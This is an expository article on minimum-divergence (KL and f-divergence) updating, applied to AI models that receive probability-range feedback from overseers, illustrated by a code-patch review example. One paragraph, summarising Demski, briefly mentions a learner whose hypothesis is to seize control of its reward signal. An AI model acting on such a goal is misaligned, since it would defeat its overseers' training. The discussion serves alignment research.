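# Minimum-divergence updating as a way for AI models to learn from probability ranges given by overseers

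## Range feedback and the nearest distribution that fits it

Minimum-divergence updating is a rule for revising probabilities when the new information is a constraint on the probabilities themselves ("the chance of rain is between 60 and 80%") rather than an observed fact ("it is raining"). Someone who follows the rule adopts the probability distribution nearest to their original one among those that satisfy the constraint. Nearness is measured by a divergence, a numerical measure of how far one distribution is from another. Statisticians and information theorists worked out most of the mathematics, and economists and philosophers have studied the rule as an account of how beliefs should change. It could also be useful in machine learning, since people who correct an AI model often know only roughly how probable something is.

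Call a person or system that gives a model corrective feedback an *overseer*, and call the feedback a *range* when it places the probability of an event between a lower and an upper bound. Suppose that a model reviews a patch, a proposed change to a program's code. It distinguishes four states that the patch could be in and gives them these probabilities:

| State of the patch | Probability |
|---|---|
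| Flaw, remotely exploitable | 0.06 |
| Flaw, not exploitable | 0.24 |
| No flaw, good style | 0.50 |
| No flaw, poor style | 0.20 |

The two flaw states have a total probability of 0.30. A security engineer, acting as overseer, then tells the model that the probability of a flaw is 60 to 80%. The engineer has not mentioned exploitability or style, but the model must still assign a new probability to every state.

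### Why an overseer might give a range

The engineer may have spotted a memory operation that looks unsafe but not traced whether outside input can reach it. A yes-or-no label would be a guess. A score of exactly 0.70 would convey more precision than the engineer has, and ranking this patch as worse than another would leave open how likely either one is to contain a flaw. A range lets the engineer claim only what they are willing to defend.

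Annotators who label training data face a similar difficulty. Wang and Chau (2026), in *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation*, trace it to disagreement between annotators, incomplete information about the label and different readings of it. They note that under majority voting, a unanimous panel and a badly split one can produce the same label. A soft label, which is a single probability distribution over the classes (often the share of annotators who chose each), preserves the split but still requires exact probabilities. Wang and Chau instead let the label be a set of distributions, with an ordinary label as the special case of a set with one member. If an annotator gives a picture at least a 70% probability of showing a cat, the set includes 70% cat and 30% dog, as well as 90% cat with the rest divided between dog and fox.

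Software can also produce ranges. When one language model grades another's answers, a single score doesn't show how reliable the grade is. In *Range-GRPO*, Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026) put an interval around the predicted reward for each new answer, based on how far predicted rewards differed from reference rewards on a small labelled set. This technique, conformal calibration, guarantees that if the new answers are statistically interchangeable with the labelled ones, the intervals will contain the reference reward at least as often as the designer specifies, say 90% of the time. The guarantee holds on average, not for each answer. It also weakens as training changes the model's answers, which Lee and colleagues try to correct by reweighting the labelled cases. The rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the intervals are probability ranges only if the reward represents a probability.

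A range has *coverage* if it contains the true probability. Wang and Chau assume the equivalent for their sets of distributions when they prove that their method learns well. But a range that an engineer gives in good faith may not contain the true probability.

### Feedback on any proposition

Another motive comes from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. In *Learning Normativity*, the researcher Abram Demski argues that a learner should be able to cope when no type of feedback is fully trustworthy. Demski's main example is language learning. Children learn correct usage even though speakers make mistakes, dictionaries can contain misspellings, and the grammar rules that anyone can state hold only most of the time.

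A learner in that position needs some way to take in uncertain feedback. The overseer could give exact probabilities, such as labelling an image 90% cat, 9% dog and 1% everything else, so that later evidence can still overturn the label. But the overseer then has to be confident that those figures are correct, and Demski expects this to be a big problem in practice. With virtual evidence, a method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the overseer gives only the direction and strength of the evidence, and the model's final probability depends on its starting one. A range would fall between these two options. The overseer makes a claim about the probability itself, as with exact probabilities, but does not have to get an exact figure right.

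Demski later proposed that feedback should be *complete*, meaning that the people who train a system should be able to give feedback on anything it represents, not only on its outputs or rewards. The proposal is set in logical induction, a theory in which probabilities are prices on a market where trading programs bet against one another. Trainers give feedback by adding a trader to this market. A trader that stands for "this is true" buys the proposition at any price up to a dollar. Demski also describes a trader that buys when the price drops below 3 cents, sells when it rises above 5 cents, and otherwise does nothing. This trader is in effect a probability range of 3 to 5%, and the amount of money behind it determines whether the price has to stay in that range or only tends towards it.

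The argument for completeness is that narrower feedback cannot exclude some hypotheses. In reinforcement learning, a trainer supplies rewards, and the hypothesis that the goal is to seize control of the reward signal can fit those rewards as well as the intended hypothesis does. The trainer would need a way to give feedback against the hypothesis itself. Demski regards completeness as necessary for safety but far from sufficient, because trainers would still have to recognise the bad hypotheses. Demski also leaves open which learning guarantees such a system would have. If the proposal is on the right track, overseers could give ranges for much more than final answers. The engineer might give one range for "this patch has a flaw" and another for "the model's stated reason for trusting this patch is sound".

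### Constraint sets and divergences

The model's distribution before the feedback is the *prior*, p. The *constraint set* contains all the distributions that agree with the feedback. For the engineer's range, these are the distributions q with q(flaw) between 0.60 and 0.80. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2025) uses such sets to represent many kinds of information, such as an exact probability, a range (an urn of 100 balls holds between 30 and 50 green ones) or a ranking (one candidate is more likely to win than another).

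A set is *convex* if it contains every mixture of any two of its members. A range always gives a convex set, because mixing two distributions that assign the flaw probabilities of, say, 0.62 and 0.78 always gives a probability between those values. "Either 10% or 90%" does not give a convex set, because an even mixture of the two assigns the flaw a probability of 50%. A convex set of distributions that represents someone's beliefs or serves as a training label is called a *credal set*.

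The best-known divergence is the Kullback–Leibler or *KL divergence*,

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(s) ln( q(s) / p(s) ),

where the sum runs over the states s. It is zero when q and p are the same and positive otherwise. Harremoës (2022), in *Unnormalized Measures in Information Theory*, interprets it through codes, as the average extra length of a message when the sender uses the best code for p although the messages really follow q.

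KL divergence is not symmetric, so its two directions need separate names. *Projection KL* is KL(new‖prior), and *inverse KL* is KL(prior‖new). Authors disagree about which to call plain "KL"; Dominiak and colleagues, for example, use it for inverse KL.

Both directions belong to a larger family, the *f-divergences*. Choose a convex function f that is zero at 1 and nowhere negative, and define

D_f(q, p) = Σ p(s) f( q(s) / p(s) ).

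With p as the prior and q as the new distribution, f(x) = x ln x − (x − 1) gives projection KL, and f(x) = −ln x + x − 1 gives inverse KL. Whatever the choice of f, the divergence depends on the factor by which each state's probability grows or shrinks, weighted by the state's prior probability.

The *projection* of the prior is the member of the constraint set with the smallest divergence from the prior, measured by default with projection KL. Shi and Estep (2026), in *An iterative procedure for statistical calibration*, state a result due to the information theorist Imre Csiszár: exactly one projection exists if the constraint set is convex and closed (it includes its own boundary) and at least one member has a finite divergence from the prior. The engineer's range meets these conditions. If the model had given the flaw a probability of exactly 0, however, every distribution in the range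 would have infinite divergence from the prior, and no projection would exist. Minimising inverse KL over a convex set is called reverse information projection. *Reverse Information Projections and Optimal E-statistics* (2023) gives the corresponding theorem, in which the solution's total probability can in general be less than one. That cannot happen with the patch's four states, which all have positive probability.

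### From certainty to an exact figure

*Conditioning* is Bayes' rule for a proposition learned for certain. If the engineer demonstrates the flaw, the model discards the two states without a flaw and rescales the others to add up to 1, so 0.06 and 0.24 become 0.20 and 0.80. Harremoës notes that this is a special case of information projection, in which the constraint set contains the distributions with q(flaw) = 1 and conditioning gives the one nearest the prior. Minimizing inverse KL gives that answer only in the limit as q(flaw) approaches 1, because KL(prior‖new) is infinite whenever the new distribution assigns zero probability to a state that the prior did not.

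*Jeffrey conditioning*, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, handles feedback that gives an event a new probability short of certainty. The event takes that probability, and all probabilities conditional on the event or on its negation stay the same. *The Mathematics of Changing One's Mind* (Jacobs, 2019) gives a medical example. A disease affects 1% of people, and a test for it is positive for 90% of those who have it and 5% of those who do not. The chance of disease is about 15% after a positive result and 0.1% after a negative one. If someone reads the result in the dark and is 80% sure that it is positive, Jeffrey conditioning weights these two probabilities by 0.8 and 0.2, which gives a 12% chance of disease.

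Pearl's virtual evidence gives 3% for the same case, because the two methods interpret "80% sure" differently. Under Jeffrey's rule, it means that a positive result now has probability 0.8, all things considered. Under Pearl's, it means that the glimpse in the dark favours a positive result by four to one, which must still be combined with how rare positive results are. Jacobs describes Jeffrey's rule as correcting one's beliefs and Pearl's as improving them, but concedes that this is vague guidance on when to use each.

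If the engineer had said exactly 60%, Jeffrey conditioning would double the probabilities of both flaw states and multiply those of the other two by 0.40/0.70, or about 0.571. Dominiak and colleagues prove that minimising any f-divergence gives the same answer, provided f is strictly convex and smooth and the prior gives every state nonzero probability.

### The result for one range

A range leaves the exact figure open, and the minimisation fills it in. Under the same conditions, Dominiak and colleagues show, the event's probability moves to the point of the range nearest its old value, and Jeffrey conditioning on that value supplies the rest. Since 0.30 lies below the engineer's range, P(flaw) moves to the lower bound, 0.60:

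| State of the patch | Prior | After "60 to 80%" |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw, remotely exploitable | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Flaw, not exploitable | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| No flaw, good style | 0.50 | 0.286 |
| No flaw, poor style | 0.20 | 0.114 |

An exploitable flaw is still a quarter as likely as an unexploitable one, and among patches without a flaw, good style is still two and a half times as likely as poor style.

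The projection KL of the new distribution from the prior is 0.192. It would have been 0.339 with P(flaw) at the middle of the range and 0.534 with P(flaw) at 0.80. For inverse KL the three figures are 0.184, 0.339 and 0.583, so the lower bound again gives the smallest divergence. The 0.60 could also be split differently between the two flaw states, for instance by leaving the exploitable one at 0.06 and raising the unexploitable one to 0.54. That satisfies the engineer just as well, but the projection KL rises to 0.214.

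Some distances outside the family change the proportions. Dominiak and colleagues mention Euclidean (straight-line) distance, which ignores the prior odds between states. Minimizing it would add 0.15 to each flaw state and take 0.15 from each of the others, leaving 0.21, 0.39, 0.35 and 0.05. P(flaw) is still 0.60, but an exploitable flaw is now more than half as likely as an unexploitable one, although the engineer gave no information about exploitability.

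The update depends on the model's prior. If the prior puts P(flaw) at 0.70, it is already in the constraint set given by the engineer's range, so the minimum divergence is zero and all four probabilities stay the same. If the prior puts P(flaw) at 0.95, which is above the range, the update lowers it to the upper bound, 0.80. The probability of each flaw state falls by about a sixth, and the probability of each of the other two states quadruples, raising their total from 0.05 to 0.20.

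At most one bound affects how a given prior is updated. Starting from 0.30, the model would have reached the same distribution if the engineer had said "at least 60%" or "60 to 65%". Dominiak and colleagues adopt a general version of this as an axiom they call Informational Betweenness. If a wide constraint set and a narrower one inside it lead to the same beliefs, so must any set between them.

Projection is one of three positions on how a model should respond to the engineer. A model that projects adopts the distribution in the constraint set nearest to its prior, which here has P(flaw) at 0.60. A model that conditions on the range as evidence treats the engineer's statement as an event, estimates how probable that statement was in each state of the patch, and applies Bayes' rule. A model that keeps the whole range holds a credal set in which P(flaw) runs from 0.60 to 0.80, without choosing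 one member as its belief.

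## The case for moving to the nearest distribution

Defenders of projection hold that the model should change only what the engineer's range forces it to change. Minimising a divergence achieves this, and a short calculation shows why the choice of f-divergence does not matter for a single range.

### Deriving the update

Suppose first that the engineer had given an exact figure, x, for P(flaw). The model needs new probabilities q(s) that make the divergence

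Σ p(s) f( q(s) / p(s) )

as small as possible under two conditions: all four probabilities add up to 1, and those of the two flaw states add up to x. Lagrange multipliers are the usual tool for such problems. Each condition gets a number, its multiplier, which works like a price on probability. At the minimum, the rate at which the divergence grows with q(s) must equal the total price on state s. Otherwise the model could lower the divergence by moving a little probability from one state to another. Write λ for the multiplier on the overall total and μ for the one on the flaw states. The growth rate is f′(q(s)/p(s)), where f′ is the derivative of f, so

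f′( q(s) / p(s) ) = λ + μ for the states with a flaw,

f′( q(s) / p(s) ) = λ for the states without one.

The right-hand side is the same for both flaw states. If f is strictly convex, f′ never takes the same value twice, so both flaw states must have the same ratio of new to old probability. The same goes for the two states without a flaw. The flaw states must total x and the other two 1 − x, so the ratios are x/0.30 and (1 − x)/0.70, which is Jeffrey conditioning. The choice of f affects the multipliers but not the ratios.

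Dominiak and colleagues rule out the remaining possibility, that the minimum gives some state a probability of zero, where the growth rates need not match. A flaw state at zero would have a lower growth rate than the other flaw state, so shifting a little probability to it would reduce the divergence.

With a range, x itself can vary between 0.60 and 0.80. Putting the two ratios into the divergence gives

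D(x) = 0.30 f( x / 0.30 ) + 0.70 f( (1 − x) / 0.70 ),

and its slope is f′(x/0.30) − f′((1 − x)/0.70). When x is above 0.30, the first ratio is greater than 1 and the second is less than 1, so the slope is positive. When x is below 0.30, the slope is negative. The divergence therefore rises steadily as x moves away from 0.30 in either direction, and the best point in the range is the one nearest to 0.30. Strict convexity is again all that the argument needs, although feedback richer than a single range can make different divergences disagree.

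For projection KL, f′(r) is ln r, so the solution has a simple form. The model multiplies the probability of each flaw state by e^μ and then rescales all four probabilities to add up to 1. Here the odds of a flaw grow by a factor of e^μ = 3.5, from 3:7 to 3:2. The multiplier, μ = ln 3.5 ≈ 1.25, is the slope of the divergence at a flaw probability of 0.60, so each further percentage point would add about 0.0125 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms).

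### Why minimise a distance at all?

The calculation assumes that the model should minimise some quantity. Several authors have tried to derive this assumption from axioms that any reasonable update should meet.

The 2025 theorem of Dominiak and colleagues concerns an agent who ranks bets by their expected utility and ranks them again after learning a constraint set. The axiom of *Compliance* requires an agent who learns one exact distribution to adopt it. *Responsiveness* requires two constraint sets that lead to the same preferences to share at least one distribution. Together, these axioms imply that the new beliefs lie in the constraint set. Suppose the engineer's range leads the agent to a distribution q. The message "exactly q" would also lead the agent to q, by Compliance. The range and the set containing only q therefore lead to the same preferences, so they must overlap by Responsiveness,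 which means q lies in the range.

Neither axiom ties the new beliefs to the old ones. An agent that ignored its prior and always went to the upper bound could satisfy both. The connection comes from Informational Betweenness. Under this axiom, an agent that picks the same distribution from a wide constraint set and from a narrow one inside it must also pick that distribution from every set between them. So if the agent picks q from a wide set, it must pick q from any narrower set that still contains q, because that set lies between the wide one and the set containing q alone. Its choices between pairs of distributions therefore cannot form a cycle, because whichever distribution it picks from a set of three, it must also pick from each pair in that set that includes it. The choices form a ranking, and the agent always adopts the highest-ranked member of the constraint set. With no information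 it keeps its prior, so the prior ranks first. Dominiak and colleagues credit Informational Betweenness with most of the behavioural content of their model. Two more technical axioms turn the ranking into a numerical distance from the prior.

That distance could still be Euclidean, which changes the odds between the two flaw states. The axiom of *Informational Dynamic Consistency* excludes it. For example, a bet that pays $4 if the patch has an exploitable flaw and a bet that pays $1 if it has an unexploitable one are both worth 24 cents on the prior. If the agent then learns only an exact figure for P(flaw), the axiom requires it to remain indifferent between them. Jeffrey conditioning on 0.60 makes both bets worth 48 cents. The Euclidean update makes them worth 84 and 39 cents, so the agent would start to prefer the bet on exploitability even though the engineer had given it no reason to.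 Dominiak and colleagues show that, among distances that add up a strictly convex term for each state, essentially only the f-divergences satisfy the axiom.

Csiszár (1991) had reached similar conclusions from a different problem, reconstructing an unknown quantity from a few measurements and a prior guess. *Why Least Squares and Maximum Entropy?* proves that a method of selection meets some basic postulates if and only if it minimises a function. When there is a prior guess, the function measures distance from it. Adding one further postulate narrows the choice to the f-divergences, and adding a different one instead narrows it to the Bregman divergences, which include squared Euclidean distance. Projection KL belongs to both families.

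### What Shore and Johnson's axioms add

The best-known axioms come from Shore and Johnson's 1980 paper, *Axiomatic Derivation of the Principle of Maximum Entropy*. It considers information in the form of constraints on expected values, which include constraints on the probability of an event. Korbel's *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (2026) reviews the four axioms. The update must have a unique result, and that result must not depend on how one labels the states. *Subset independence* requires the same result whether one updates separate groups of states one at a time or all at once, and *system independence* requires the same result whether one updates independent systems separately or jointly. Shore and Johnson concluded that only minimising projection KL satisfies all four axioms.

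The subset independence axiom matters most for the engineer's range. Hunter (2013), in *Uncertain Reasoning using Maximum Entropy Inference*, shows that when new information concerns only the probabilities of the groups, such as "flaw" and "no flaw", the axiom requires all probabilities conditional on a group to stay the same. If the engineer gives an exact figure instead of a range, this is Jeffrey conditioning. The axiom therefore comes close to assuming the result that defenders of projection want.

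Hunter presents two counterexamples to the axiom. In the first, due to the philosopher Brian Skyrms, you learn that a coin's physical chance of landing heads is two thirds. This gives you reason to doubt that the coin came from the US Mint, so your probability that it did, conditional on its landing heads next time, should fall. The axiom holds that probability fixed. The second counterexample concerns the believer's own actions. In Hunter's version, you must open one of two doors, and there is a tiger behind one. You choose a door based on where you think the tiger is, whether or not you are right. A model could be in the same position if it has a probability for its own approval of the patch. When its P(flaw) rises from 0.30 to 0.60, it becomes less likely to approve the patch even if there is a flaw, so its probability of approval conditional on a flaw should fall.

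Hunter believes that a defender can answer these cases but does not say how. Hunter concludes that the axioms alone are not enough to make the case, and that it would be circular to accept subset independence because projection satisfies it. Hunter relies instead on an older and less formal idea, that an inference should go beyond the given information as little as possible, together with an argument that KL divergence measures information in the ordinary sense.

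Subset independence seems reasonable for the four states of the patch as long as the engineer is judging this patch. It seems less reasonable if the engineer's figure is also evidence about where the patch came from, as the chance of heads is evidence about the coin.

### Uffink's criticism and the replies

System independence is supposed to be the axiom that picks out KL divergence. According to *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference* (2018), the other three axioms allow any measure that is a sum of one term per state, and system independence then restricts the form of that term. *The Inference Framework* (2022) quotes the physicist John Skilling, who called the corresponding requirement in his separate derivation "the crucial axiom".

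The philosopher of physics Jos Uffink disputed that the axiom accomplishes this. In *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?* (1997), he finds that the uniqueness proofs contain errors or rest on unreasonably strong assumptions. A wider class of rules, based on the Rényi entropies (a family of measures of uncertainty with one adjustable parameter), also satisfies the reasonable part of the axioms.

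Korbel traces the disagreement to two readings of system independence. Suppose the model reviews two patches from unrelated projects, gives each a 0.30 probability of a flaw and treats them as independent. An overseer then says "60%" about each. On the weaker reading, a joint update must give each patch the same probabilities as a separate update would. On the stronger reading, the patches must also remain independent, so the probability of a flaw in both is 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36. Projection KL gives 0.36, whereas inverse KL gives about 0.42. Uffink's whole class satisfies the weaker reading, but only the standard logarithmic measure satisfies the stronger one.

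Physicists have long disagreed about whether the stronger reading is reasonable, in an exchange that Korbel recounts. Steve Pressé and colleagues argued that other measures introduce biases that the data do not warrant. Constantino Tsallis, after whom one of the rival entropies is named, questioned whether their interpretation suits strongly correlated systems. *Generalized Maximum Entropy* (2025) supports Tsallis's position on the grounds that real systems often violate strong independence, and illustrates this with applications from economics and ecology. Researchers have even disputed whether the Rényi entropies satisfy the original axioms. Oikonomou and Bagci argued in *Rényi entropy yields artificial biases not in the data and incorrect updating* (2018) that they fail both independence axioms, but in a *Comment* on that paper, Jizba and Korbel (2019) found no violation. Korbel thinks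 one should impose independence when it is part of the information, but not infer it merely because the constraints on two systems are separate.

Caticha and Giffin (2006), in *Updating Probabilities*, try to recover uniqueness from a weaker premise. They consider only systems known to be independent, and they impose that independence explicitly instead of expecting the divergence to preserve it. This leaves a family of measures with a parameter η, where η = 0 gives projection KL and η = −1 gives inverse KL. They then argue that η must be the same everywhere. If a system on Earth required one value and an independent system in a distant galaxy required another, no value would work for the two together. They choose η = 0 because statistical mechanics can be derived as inference with that value, and it succeeds for every system at or near thermal equilibrium.

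That last step is a weak reason for using projection KL on an engineer's opinion of a patch. It assumes that one rule must cover every inference, from gases to code review. A critic who rejects that assumption can accept that η = 0 works for gases without accepting it for code review.

A better reply is that a model that *updates* already has a view, in its prior, on whether two patches are related. If it regards them as unrelated, and neither "60%" bears on that, it has no reason to start regarding them as related. *The Inferential Design of Entropy and its Application to Quantum Measurements* (2018) defends criteria of this sort as instructions about when not to update. Much of the physicists' debate, by contrast, is about *assigning* probabilities to a system whose correlations nobody knows, and there a starting distribution without correlations may express only ignorance. The stronger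 reading is therefore easier to defend for a model with a considered prior than for a physicist with no information about correlations.

The answer to a single range is the same for every member of Caticha and Giffin's family, because each is an f-divergence with a strictly convex f. The axioms support that answer more firmly than they support any particular divergence. For example, when Dominiak and colleagues add axioms to single out one f-divergence, they get inverse KL, the opposite direction to Shore and Johnson's.

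### A guarantee of getting closer to the truth

An update can satisfy every axiom and still make a model less accurate. For accuracy, defenders can appeal to the *Pythagorean inequality*. It applies when the range has coverage, so that the constraint set contains the true distribution, t. Write q* for the projection of the prior p. Then

KL(t‖p) ≥ KL(t‖q*) + KL(q*‖p).

The divergence from the truth falls by at least the distance the model moved. This result is called the Pythagorean inequality because, in geometry, squared distances obey the same inequality when a point moves to the nearest part of a convex region.

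The proof takes a few lines. Because the constraint set is convex, it contains every mixture (1 − ε)q* + εt with ε between 0 and 1. No such mixture is nearer to the prior than q* is, so the divergence from the prior cannot start to fall as ε rises from zero. Its slope at ε = 0 is

Σ ( t(s) − q*(s) ) ln( q*(s) / p(s) ),

which must therefore be zero or positive. Rearranging gives

Σ t(s) ln( q*(s) / p(s) ) ≥ Σ q*(s) ln( q*(s) / p(s) ).

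The right-hand side is KL(q*‖p), the distance moved. The left-hand side equals KL(t‖p) − KL(t‖q*), because ln(q*/p) is ln(t/p) minus ln(t/q*). Substituting these expressions gives the inequality.

Suppose that the true probability of a flaw is 0.70 and that the model is right about the odds within each group. When the model moves from 0.30 to the lower bound of 0.60, its divergence from the truth falls from 0.339 nats to 0.022. This fall of 0.317 exceeds the distance moved, 0.192, by 0.125. The surplus equals the multiplier, 1.25, times the gap of 0.10 between the true probability and the lower bound. If the true probability were exactly 0.60, there would be no surplus, and the divergence would fall from 0.192 to zero.

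The guarantee holds even if the model is wrong about exploitability, though the update does not correct that error. Suppose half of all flaws are exploitable but the model's estimate is a fifth. The error adds 0.156 nats to the divergence both before and after the update, so the divergence falls from 0.495 to 0.178 nats and the improvement is still 0.317. Every f-divergence in the family gives the same update for a single range, so a model that minimises a different one gets the same improvement, measured in KL divergence.

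Moving to the nearest distribution can take the model further from the truth if the set of permitted distributions isn't convex. Suppose the model starts with P(flaw) at 0.45 and learns that the true figure is either 0.10 or 0.90. It moves to 0.10, the nearer option. If the truth is 0.90, its divergence from the truth rises from 0.453 to 1.758 nats, even though the feedback was correct. The same can happen with a convex range that excludes the truth.

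### The best guaranteed improvement

The inequality shows that projection improves the model, but other moves into the range might improve it more. In the example with the truth at 0.70, moving to the middle of the range would have reduced the divergence to zero. One reason to prefer the projection anyway is a worst-case argument associated with the information theorist Flemming Topsøe and developed by Peter Grünwald and Philip Dawid in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*.

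Suppose the model's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual state. If the true distribution is t, the expected gain from replacing p with q is Σ t(s) ln(q(s)/p(s)). The model picks q, and an adversary then picks t from the constraint set. By the Pythagorean inequality, picking the projection q* gives an expected gain of at least KL(q*‖p) whatever the adversary does. No other q guarantees as much, because the adversary could pick t = q*. The expected log score is highest when the model's probabilities match the true ones, so any other q would then gain less than KL(q*‖p).

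The table gives the expected gains for three possible updates, all of which preserve the odds within each group:

| New P(flaw) | Gain if truth is 0.60 | Gain if truth is 0.70 | Gain if truth is 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (projection) | 0.192 | 0.317 | 0.443 |
| 0.70 | 0.169 | 0.339 | 0.508 |
| 0.80 | 0.087 | 0.311 | 0.534 |

The smallest gain in each row is the one the model can count on, and it is largest for the projection.

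The same reasoning explains why the model should keep the odds within each group unchanged. The constraint set includes distributions in which every flaw is exploitable and others in which none is, and the adversary can choose any of them. Suppose the model raised P(flaw) to 0.60 but left the exploitable state at 0.06 and gave the other flaw state 0.54. If the true P(flaw) were 0.60 and every flaw were exploitable, the model would do 0.224 nats worse than if it had ignored the engineer. With the projection, it would do 0.192 nats better than if it had ignored the engineer.

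The worst-case argument, however, favours projection only if gains should be measured from the prior. One could instead measure how far each update falls short of the best possible one. If the truth is 0.80, the projection gains 0.443 nats of a possible 0.534, a shortfall of 0.091. The middle of the range never falls short by more than 0.026. Someone who wanted to limit the largest shortfall would therefore choose a point very close to 0.70, regardless of the prior's P(flaw). When the range has coverage and excludes the prior's figure, the model has just learned that this figure was wrong, and an overseer might reasonably ask why it should still determine which end of the range the model moves to.

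### When Bayes' rule leads to the projection

One reason to move to the nearest distribution is that, for some ranges, the ordinary use of Bayes' rule gives nearly the same result. For example, a model might be about to review a large batch of patches, which it treats as independent draws from its prior. Someone has already audited the whole batch and reports that 60 to 80% of the patches have flaws. Because this is a fact about the batch, the model can condition on it to work out the probability that any one patch has a flaw.

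The answer is 62.5% for a batch of 10, 60.4% for 100, and about 60.04% for 1,000. These figures are close to 60% because, if flaws really occur at a rate of 30%, high counts are so improbable that most of the probability within the range falls on the lowest count. In a batch of 100, exactly 60 flawed patches is about two million times as probable as exactly 70. The report concerns only the number of flaws, so it doesn't alter the odds within each group. As the batch grows, the model's distribution for a single patch approaches the projection.

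The general result, the *conditional limit theorem*, builds on Sanov's theorem, by which the probability that the frequencies in n independent draws fall in a given set shrinks roughly as e^(−nD). Here D is the smallest projection KL between the prior and any member of the set. D is 0.192 for the range of 60 to 80% and 0.339 for a frequency of 70%, so as n grows, frequencies near 60% account for almost all the probability in the range. *Sanov property, generalized I-projection and a conditional limit theorem* (Csiszár, 1984) covers convex sets in general. It shows that, given that the frequencies fall in the set, any fixed number of the draws behave increasingly like independent draws from the projection as n grows. The theorem also gives a reason to choose projection KL, which the single-range calculation could not.

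But the theorem assumes the model is certain that its prior correctly describes how patches arise. If flaws occur at a rate of 30%, only about one batch of 100 in two billion will have 60 or more flawed patches. A sensible reviewer who saw such a batch would suspect that the rate was not 30%. Suppose the model initially assigns a one-in-a-million probability to the batch coming from a careless contributor with a flaw rate of 70%. After the report, that hypothesis is almost certain, and the probability of a flaw in any one patch is about 70%. Even a small doubt about the prior can therefore move the model's estimate from the edge of the range to the middle.

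*Conditioning by Rare Sources* (Grendar, 2006) proves a related theorem that covers some of these cases. The theorem applies when the model does not know which distribution, or source, generates its data, and conditions on the source lying in a convex set. As data accumulate, the probability concentrates on the member of the set that best accounts for them, which is the one that minimises inverse KL from the observed frequencies. If the model's 30% summarises a long record of past patches, and it then learns that the underlying rate is between 60 and 80%, it should settle on 60%, provided its initial distribution over possible rates did not rule out values near 60%. Projection KL and inverse KL give the same answer for a single range, so both theorems lead to the same update here.

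Both theorems fit an overseer who says "60 to 80% of patches like this one have flaws" much better than one who says "I am 60 to 80% sure that this patch has a flaw". The first statement gives the model a count or a rate to condition on, while the second describes the overseer's confidence about a single patch, which either has a flaw or does not. Even if the model treats the second range as a frequency among all the patches about which the overseer would say the same thing, those patches are not a random sample from the model's prior, because the overseer's judgement selected them. To condition on the statement, the model would need to know how often the overseer says such things about good patches and about bad ones. In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern show that in some very simple settings, minimising KL divergence almost never gives the right answer once one accounts for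 how the information came to be given.

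## The case for treating a range as evidence

A Bayesian would first ask how often this engineer says "60 to 80%" about patches that have a flaw, and how often about patches that don't. Those two rates determine how strongly the statement counts as evidence of a flaw, and projection doesn't use them.

Grove and Halpern (1997), in *Probability Update*, contrast two ways of reading a message about probabilities. The receiver can read it as a constraint, which is an order: "Make your beliefs be such that this is true!" The receiver can also read it as a factual claim about what the sender believes, and then has to work out what follows. Grove and Halpern prefer the second reading because the message usually isn't true of the receiver's own beliefs when it arrives, so it is hard to see what true information an order would contain.

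### Two reviewers who agree

Suppose the model and the engineer both start with a 0.50 probability that the patch has a flaw. The model reads the code, the engineer runs it under a memory checker, and each arrives at 0.70. Their evidence is conditionally independent, meaning that if we already knew whether the patch had a flaw, what one found would not help us predict what the other found. The engineer then reports "60 to 80%".

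Moving from 0.50 to 0.70 changes the odds of a flaw from 1:1 to 7:3, so each reviewer's evidence must be 7/3 times as likely if there is a flaw as if there is none. The model already has its own factor of 7/3, and the engineer's report adds a second, which makes the odds 49:9, a probability of about 0.845. That is outside the engineer's range, although the engineer has made no mistake. Projection leaves the model at 0.70, which is already within the range. If 0.845 is correct, a model that stays at 0.70 loses about 0.057 nats of expected log score.

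The range doesn't give the engineer's exact figure, and the calculation assumes that the figures behind such reports average 0.70. An average of 0.60 would give 0.778, and one of 0.80 would give 0.903. The result is above the range whenever the average is more than about 0.63.

In other cases with the same numbers, the model should not change its probability. If both reviewers read the same test log, the engineer's report adds no new evidence. Or the engineer may have already taken the model's findings into account, so that 0.70 is the engineer's verdict on all the evidence. Projection gives 0.70 in all these cases, while conditioning gives 0.845 or 0.70 depending on how the engineer arrived at the figure.

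Conditioning can also give a probability below the range. If the model's own evidence had taken it from 0.50 down to 0.30, the two findings would cancel and the right answer would be 0.50, whereas projection would move the model to 0.60. The engineer's range describes what the engineer's evidence supports, which may not be what the combined evidence supports. If the "true probability" means the probability given everything the two reviewers know, the range does not contain it in either example, so the guarantee that projection brings a model closer to the truth does not apply.

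### When a report is likelier in some states than in others

The engineer's report can also bear on matters that the engineer never mentioned. Return to the four states of the patch, with a prior P(flaw) of 0.30. An engineer who finds a remotely exploitable flaw has usually traced the whole attack, and so says "over 90%". Reports of "60 to 80%" come mostly from flaws that nobody could trace to an outside input, with some false alarms caused by messy code. The third column gives invented but plausible figures for how often the engineer makes this report in each state:

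| State of the patch | Prior | Chance of the report | After conditioning | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw, remotely exploitable | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.041 | 0.12 |
| Flaw, not exploitable | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.658 | 0.48 |
| No flaw, good style | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.137 | 0.286 |
| No flaw, poor style | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.164 | 0.114 |

Conditioning multiplies the second column by the third and rescales. The resulting P(flaw) is 0.70, in the middle of the engineer's range, so nothing is wrong with the report. But conditioning lowers the probability of an exploitable flaw by about a third, while projection doubles it.

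Grünwald and Halpern state exactly when this cannot happen. They compare updating in a "naive" space, which contains only the states, with conditioning in a "sophisticated" space, which pairs each state with each statement that the overseer might make in it. Suppose that a statement gives exact probabilities to groups that divide up the states, such as "flaw" and "no flaw". Suppose also that it is accurate, so that the groups really do have those probabilities given that the overseer made the statement. Jeffrey conditioning then agrees with conditioning in the larger space if and only if

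P(statement | s) = P(statement | s′) whenever s and s′ belong to the same group.

In the table, the chances are 0.10 and 0.40 in one group and 0.04 and 0.12 in the other, so the condition fails twice.

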